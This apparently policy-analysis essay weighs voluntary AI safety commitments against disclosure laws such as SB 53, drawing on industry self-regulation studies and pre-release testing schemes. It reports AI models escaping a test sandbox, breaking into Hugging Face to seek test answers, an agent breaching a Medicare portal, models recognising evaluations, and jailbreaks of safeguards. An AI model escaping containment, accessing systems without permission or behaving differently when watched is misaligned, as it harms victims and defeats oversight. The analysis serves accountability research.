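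The study is strong evidence that the commitments were badly designed, but only weak evidence that companies broke them. More than a year after the first companies signed, an outsider who read hundreds of documents could not tell which companies had kept their commitments. A company that ignored a promise about security was unlikely to be found out and faced no penalty if it was. It could also openly drop a promise when competition made it hard to keep.

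### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the American chemical industry collapsed, and in 1989 the industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes like this one, finds that they arise in industries that the public regards as unsafe or unable to control themselves. Many people now see AI companies in a similar way.

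Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices. But its codes set no limits on how much pollution a company could emit. Each company set its own targets, chose how to meet them, and reported on its own progress every year. No independent party had to check that progress, and when researchers studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers' safety frameworks had much the same structure before laws made some of them binding.

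King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced pollution. They used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. In some statistical models members cut it more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

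The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly half over the decade. Members' falling emissions alone would suggest that Responsible Care succeeded, but the programme looks ineffective when members are compared with non-members. King and Lenox cautioned that members might have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme might also have helped with accidents or worker safety, which the data did not cover.

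*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) names three problems with self-regulation. Poor performers may join to borrow the other members' good reputation, members may sign and then make no effort, and outsiders may benefit from the industry's better image without contributing. Poor performers do not seem to have rushed to join the White House commitments, since the earliest signatories had the best scores. The risk that companies sign and do little is harder to dismiss, because Wang and colleagues could not rule it out.

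King and Lenox could do their study because a federal law made factories report their toxic emissions. Without that data, the association's claims about its voluntary programme would have been very hard to test. AI has no agreed unit of risk that every developer must report, so nobody can yet compare developers that signed the 2023 commitments with those that didn't in the way King and Lenox compared chemical plants.

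King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice showed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes discipline their members through outside campaigners or the threat of regulation. They also judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum in which to revise the rules. Governments can also offer rewards. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which firms certified as "clean" could in effect delay inspections and possible fines.

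Responsible Care later added "mandatory compliance and auditing features", which the trade magazine Chemical Processing praised, and King reports that his research with Lenox helped to improve the programme. The 2023 AI commitments had no independent check of compliance. The accord of September 2026, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors, comes closer to what King describes.

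### The best case for voluntary measures

The strongest argument for voluntary measures is that an early law could require the wrong test. Defenders of SB 53 use the same argument to justify leaving methods open. Wang and colleagues criticize the commitments but accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. A company can also use one approach across countries with different legal systems.

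Voluntary measures can also be adopted faster than laws. The first companies made their promises about two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and SB 53 came later still. The White House intended the commitments to fill that gap, and they were to last until regulation covered the same issues. On this view, comparing them with an ideal law is unfair, because for more than two years the realistic alternative in much of the world was to have no measures at all.

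Some voluntary practices later became legal requirements. Developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards when California made them compulsory, so legislators had workable examples to draw on. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers also used the first edition of the transparency index in developing the AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in Congress. Dranove and Jin describe an older example of useful disclosure without a law. In 1894, American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee, and good manufacturers could use the results to distinguish themselves from bad ones. The insurers had an interest in accurate results because they paid the claims for fire damage.

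A scorecard with no legal force can prompt companies to disclose more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) repeated the previous year's 100 indicators after only six months, but this time it asked companies to submit reports. Every company scored in both years published something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. However, many companies declined the next questionnaire.

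This case is much more persuasive about how good practices begin than about how they spread. By 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had published thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI had not. The companies most willing to experiment probably also need the least pushing, and a voluntary scheme has no good way to deal with a capable developer that declines to join.

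## What changes when disclosure becomes a legal duty

A legal duty applies even to companies that would rather not disclose. In the last two weeks of December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new compliance document and xAI published a new version of its framework. But a company bound by its own framework can rewrite it, and the most detailed evidence on how developers behave is about those rewrites.

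### How developers revise their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of what changed in a company's safety framework a reader could learn from the company's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. Seven of the developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that the company will or may do something, through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

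Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it changed, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent. With *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, the silent revision rate has two versions:

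- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, made 21 material changes. The company announced three, partially announced five and did not mention 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is therefore 18/21, or 86%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 13/21, or 62%.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. The other eight revisions contain 392 material changes. A reader could not fully identify 64% of them from the company's account, and 30% were silent.

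| Revision | New version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
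| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of the changes are substantial. Google DeepMind had defined its threshold for models that speed up AI research with the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", though DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. It did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

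Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure makes the changes sound worse than they are, partly because it leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If those count as strengthening, the share falls to just under half. Zhu also counted a change as weakening if it both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Without those changes, the 75% falls to 70%.

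Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakening changes were silent, compared with 52% of strengthening changes. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears (33% compared with 30%). Companies usually mentioned the area where they had weakened a commitment, but they were less likely to make clear that they had weakened it.

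A Claude model did the first pass of coding, Zhu reviewed the disputed and doubtful cases, and other runs and versions of Claude supplied all the reliability checks. Zhu was the only human coder, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Coding by two newer models closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and in which direction they went. It matched much less well on whether the company had announced them, with agreement of about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate looks fairly reliable, because it only fell from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The lenient rate looks much less reliable, because it fell from 53% to 30%.

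The first three revisions in the table predate SB 53, so they can't show how companies responded to it, although DeepMind's came a month after the EU's duties began. Their combined strict rate is 60%, compared with 67% for the five later revisions. With so few revisions, the rise means little, and Naver, a South Korean company, may not fall under the law. Still, there is no sign that the law made revisions easier to follow. Companies did add more commitments after it took effect, with 121 of the 173 new ones dating from 2026. That is consistent with the law's requirement that developers cover ten subjects, but Meta's rewrite alone accounts for nearly half of the additions.

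Zhu's explanation is that the laws call for the wrong kind of disclosure. California requires developers to explain why a framework changed, but not to list what changed. Europe's Code calls for a changelog that says how and why the framework changed, but a sentence about "refined processes" might be enough. Zhu proposes that developers either list every material change and its direction or publish a redline, which marks every edit in the text. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its smaller revisions but did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu checked one of the redlines and found that it marked all five material changes, while the written summaries left two of them unclear.

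xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 is harder to square with the law. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no explanation of any kind, although SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish one. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law. The company may have posted a justification somewhere that the study missed, and the Act does not define a "material modification". It would be an easy case for the attorney general to check, though.

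### Two documents instead of one

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this issue, calls the new document much thinner because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On this account, the law binds Anthropic only to the vaguer of its two sets of promises. OpenAI has had a similar pair since 28 May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to go with its older Preparedness Framework.

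A company can have legitimate reasons to keep its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. The compliance document can address a statute's requirements in order, and the voluntary policy lets the company set ambitious goals without risking a $1 million penalty whenever it misses one. If the law had required a single document, the company might have dropped those goals. But the public may give the company credit for promises that nobody can enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to a company that lied about following its voluntary policy, but nobody seems to have tested this.

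A commitment can also change as it moves between the documents. Anthropic's voluntary policy used to say it expected security audits to include independent validation of its risk assessments, sampling of its controls, and periodic tests by renowned experts. Anthropic removed those commitments from the policy in 2026. The nearest equivalent is in the compliance document, which says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The commitment became enforceable but less specific, and Zhu found that Anthropic's announcement never connected the two texts.

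The compliance document goes beyond California's law by promising a changelog, which lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so an outsider would have trouble finding out what Anthropic had legally bound itself to do in April.

### Whether the duty rewards vague rules

In at least two revisions, the developer seems to have responded to a binding framework by promising less. xAI's framework once barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing that limit in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. This broke no law at the time. The version of 30 December kept the limit, so from January a similar release could have been illegal. In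 June xAI replaced the limit with a general statement that it would decide whether each risk was acceptable.

Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft says it made the change "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a review at least once a year. Microsoft had been doing more than the law required and appears to have cut back to the legal minimum.

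However, frameworks were getting vaguer before any of this was law. Anthropic softened its promise to pause in October 2024, and DeepMind dropped its numerical example in September 2025. The share of changes that weakened a commitment was 78% before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. The duty may add to a pressure towards vagueness that already existed.

Companies have better reasons for loosening their own rules than the fear of being sued. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that its strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold means a very expensive delay, the people running the tests have a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But any firm rule that a company applies to itself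 creates the same pressure, and a looser rule could produce more honest tests. This is also a good argument for having someone outside the company judge the results.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended SB 53's lack of detail by arguing that the technology changes too fast. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but wants an independent body to write them, much as a private board writes American accounting standards under a federal regulator.

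### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI had not put them in place, so on this reading it had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

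OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that the safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified its intention in the new model's safety report. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts.

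Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, which made the claimed lack of autonomy hard to believe.

OpenAI is entitled to say what it meant, but explaining the framework's wording in the model's safety report weakens its position somewhat. If the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows.

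California's attorney general told Nolan that the office could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December, the state does not seem to have announced any action over the release. The law's disclosure rules worked well here, since outsiders spotted a possible breach within days by comparing two public documents. But no agency has to answer the question they raised, and OpenAI went on selling the model in the meantime.

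Google faced a similar complaint that month. In its framework, it promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that evaluations of the older model applied, then later said it had done additional ones. A week after the release it published a report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Midas Project suspects Deep Think had already been using.

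### Incident reports and the hacks of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had apparently inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The following week, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. According to a complaint California later filed, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

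KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to California. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the clause on models that deceive their developers could apply. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording is a little less clear, because it excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, California would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

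The Australian case took longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would not have helped here either, because nobody was hurt and a report would have gone to California's disaster agency, which has no duty to pass it on to the Australian government. Data-breach laws generally require the hacked organisation to notify others, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the breach.

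New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines were not yet in force. The EU's reporting duties were in force, but they concern serious incidents involving models on the European market, and the Commission could not enforce them until August. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers also argue the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these. That argument may not settle the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved and distinguished it from "an even more capable pre-release model".

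Most of what the public knows about these incidents therefore came from victims, investigators and the companies' own announcements. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but the difference suggests that voluntary announcements leave out many incidents.

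Voluntary disclosures also put the companies that make them at a disadvantage. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that the others' silence didn't mean they had had no escapes. OpenAI's figure of 80 soon featured prominently in a lawsuit against it. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing. A duty that covered every developer and included near misses would remove most of the advantage of staying silent.

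### Enforcement so far

California seems to have taken no public action under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months, but it has been active under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. It sued the company on 16 November.

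The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. A summary by LessWrong user Vinyas (2026) in *Vinyas's Shortform* lists violations of the same laws. Yet parts of the complaint closely resemble SB 53, such as the allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Attorney General Bonta wants money and a court order to end the risky testing. He may have preferred the older laws because they can stop conduct as well as punish it, and because they don't require the state to prove a catastrophic risk.

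The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". No court has ruled on these claims. But if the state needs a subpoena to learn that a company lost control of a model, and still struggles to get the details, it is getting very little from the reports SB 53 requires.

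Other states acted sooner. In early August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that led to the hack. Later that month, Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, between these two events, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. If it did, that is a much larger change in conduct than any SB 53's documents have visibly produced. Publicity and the threat of legal action probably both contributed, but the victim provided the information that prompted both.

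Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months earlier, and it does not appear to have used it yet.

California may become better at this. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie guide to SB 53 with Ziosi, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the agency is at least hiring people who know the subject. Eleven months is also a short time to build a case.

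### What disclosure has achieved in other industries

Other industries have had disclosure laws for much longer, and economists have measured the effects of some of them. The Toxics Release Inventory, the source of King and Lenox's emissions data, is probably the most famous. Congress created it in 1986, two years after Bhopal, and it requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the first set of figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. It is hard to say how much the inventory contributed to the fall in emissions that King and Lenox recorded, because Congress tightened air pollution rules in 1990 and factories often estimated their own emissions.

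Drinking water provides clearer evidence. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report that lists any violations of federal standards. Large suppliers must send it to every customer, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Bennear and Olmstead used this difference in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008) to study 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can't switch to another water company, so embarrassment and complaints to local officials probably caused most of the reduction.

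In 1998 Los Angeles County began to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. For years this was a standard example of successful disclosure. Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected better data and could not confirm that the grades had reduced illness. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and as it faded, illness fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The higher scores may be real, but they do not show that fewer people became ill because of the grades.

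Publishing a flawed measure can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery by surgeon and hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjustment was imperfect because doctors can see things about a patient that are not in the data, so a surgeon could improve a published death rate by turning away the people who most needed an operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. After publication, surgeons operated on healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients did worse.

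An AI developer can do something similar by not running a test that might go badly, or by setting its thresholds where it doesn't expect to cross them. Karnofsky worries about a version of the same problem, in which the people who judge a model's capabilities come under pressure. SB 53 does little to stop this, while the EU's Code at least requires an assessment before release.

Water suppliers and restaurants also had something definite to report, because federal standards define a water violation and a county inspector gives a restaurant its grade. AI developers, however, choose their own measures, and even Illinois's auditors will check a company only against its own framework.

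The effect of disclosure also depends on who reads it. Customers can read a hygiene grade, a single letter on the door, before ordering, whereas a safety framework is a long document on a company website. Most of the people at risk from a catastrophe also aren't the developer's customers. Disclosure could still help them, because the water customers couldn't take their business elsewhere either, but they did have a short, dated list of failures that named their own supplier.

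The closest equivalent in AI would be a count of incidents at each developer, but California's yearly summaries don't name the companies, so they can't provide one.

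## How voluntary testing before release works

Under SB 53, the developer writes nearly every document that outsiders get to read, whereas in a pre-release test someone other than the developer tests the model. The United States and Britain each have a government body that runs these tests, but only with the developer's agreement.

### The agreements

Britain started first, setting up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in 2024 it had already reported results for four large language models from major companies, run several pre-release tests and begun to arrange joint testing with its American counterpart.

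The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for getting access to major new models before and after release. The institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on national security and foreign competitors.

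In May 2026 CAISI signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil report in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that the details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

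Neither of the two NIST announcements mentions a minimum testing period or an obligation to fix what the testers find.

### From access to report

Suppose the imaginary company from the discussion of SB 53 offers its new model to CAISI a month before the autumn release. The two first need to settle what kind of access the testers will get, because that determines which questions the testers can answer.

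Testers can use the finished model, with its safeguards, to find out what an ordinary user could make it do. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, they learn little about whether it could have helped, so they also need a version without the safeguards. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers who also have internal documents explaining how the safeguards work can go straight to the likely weak points. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the developers gave "deep system access" in the joint work with Britain and the United States.

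Giving testers deeper access carries more risk for the company. A criminal would want to steal a version of the model without safeguards, and a description of the safeguards would help someone get past them. A company can therefore have honest reasons for giving testers less than they ask for. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on workshops and other input from 39 experts, sets out a matrix that matches types of access to the risks they create.

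The testing itself depends on the danger:

- For cyberattacks, testers typically give the model deliberately vulnerable software and count how many challenges it solves. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, the Americans reported that it solved 45% of 40 public challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they used for comparison.
- For biological and chemical weapons, they can put questions to the model that require specialist knowledge and have experts judge the answers. Nobody can ethically test the whole path to a weapon, so these results are always indirect.
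- For safeguards, testers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, ideally ones that work on many harmful requests.
- For autonomy, they set long tasks that need tools and see how far the model gets without help.

techUK (2024), a trade association, lists misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards as the British institute's original areas of focus.

A model's score also depends on the tester's skill. A model may fail a hacking challenge on its own but pass when testers give it better tools, more attempts or a program that breaks the task into steps. The think tank IFP points out that finding the most a model can do takes experimentation, and that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to learn, for instance, whether it failed because the question was flawed. Because this work is slow, testers will usually find less in a week than in a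 month.

The company then gets feedback. Other parts of the American government can see results too, because evaluators from several agencies may take part and the TRAINS Taskforce brings together their national security experts. The public sees much less. CAISI used to publish some reports but has stopped. Britain planned from the start to publish selected results and to keep its methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for the tests. According to techUK, Britain did not intend its evaluations to label a system "safe" or "unsafe".

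The company decides how to respond to the outside evaluators' feedback. It can fix any flaws they found, delay the release or go ahead anyway. SB 53 adds only a small constraint, since the company's transparency report must mention the evaluators' role but need not include their own report.

### The procedure in the June 2026 order

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a second American route, separate from CAISI's agreements and limited to hacking ability. In the White House text, it works like this:

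1. Agencies build a classified set of tests and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, even while the model is still in development. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The terms must deal with confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and how officials may use the model.
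4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when a company releases its model to trusted partners, although Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, counts them back from public release. If a company planned to give its model to selected banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Srivastava, in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, relays a report that an earlier plan allowed more time, letting companies share models up to 90 days before public launch.

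Developers can release a model whatever officials find, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement for "development, publication, release, or distribution". It doesn't require officials to publish their results or developers to act on them. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and consult other bodies, including the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. The order doesn't name CAISI, so the government's most experienced testers of commercial models have no guaranteed role in its newest testing scheme.

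The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. On 4 August officials went through a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies submit closed models, meaning models whose weights they keep private, and that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after release. That leaves out China's leading open models, whose developers have no interest in winning Washington's favor. This is hard to count as a flaw in the framework, since no voluntary American scheme would have covered those models.

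The secrecy is harder to defend. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will face review. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the things the public did not know. Secrecy may also keep companies outside the August meeting from volunteering for a process they know nothing about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

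### What the tests have found

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The figure shows that developers do hand over models, but it includes tests done after release and doesn't measure how many tests led to a change.

The British institute's record is more informative. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude and Gemini. Its testers got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. These results are good evidence that the testers are competent and that companies' own tests miss problems. They are also slightly discouraging, because developers have known since 2023 that the institute would try to break their safeguards, and it has succeeded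 every time.

The best evidence that testing leads to fixes comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI's early access to the product helped it understand how the system worked, but it found these flaws in the version already released to the public.

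Anthropic's case is closer to the purpose of pre-release testing. The company gave both institutes prototypes of its filters for blocking help with dangerous weapons before it deployed them. The testers found several ways to get past the filters, including a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests. Anthropic says this led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. British testers also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

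These are the companies' own accounts, and a company is more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed than one it left alone. Still, the ChatGPT Agent account is believable because it is embarrassing to OpenAI. All the documented fixes concern security flaws and safeguards, which engineers can repair in days or weeks. There seems to be no public case in which a developer held back a model solely because a voluntary government test found it too capable to release, though one could exist without outsiders knowing.

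### When testers did not get the model

A testing institute may not get access to a model even when the developer is willing to provide it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Politico's reporting, cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British, announcing that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

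On 22 September the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test them, which would be the second time in a month that it had missed testing a new Anthropic model. The administration then dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For those few weeks, the testers with the best public record had no assurance of access to the newest American models.

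Parts of the American government have also had trouble getting access to models. According to IFP, CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it in April 2026, even though the agency is responsible for helping to defend the country's critical infrastructure.

### What a test can't establish

One success shows that a model can do something dangerous, but failed attempts can't rule it out, however many there are. If a jailbreak works with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

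If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by the public would produce around 100 successes. Even this calculation overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that attackers will do the same kinds of things the testers did. It puts no bound on the success rate of a method invented after the test.

A second difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes remarked during evaluations that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Removing the safeguards doesn't solve this. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and read the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning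 it.

Developers choose what to submit and when. A company can submit one model and leave out another, or hand over an early version and keep training it. It can also submit a model too late to fix any problems that testing finds. The companies that have signed testing agreements are among those with the most to gain from a reputation for safety, as were those that made the White House commitments.

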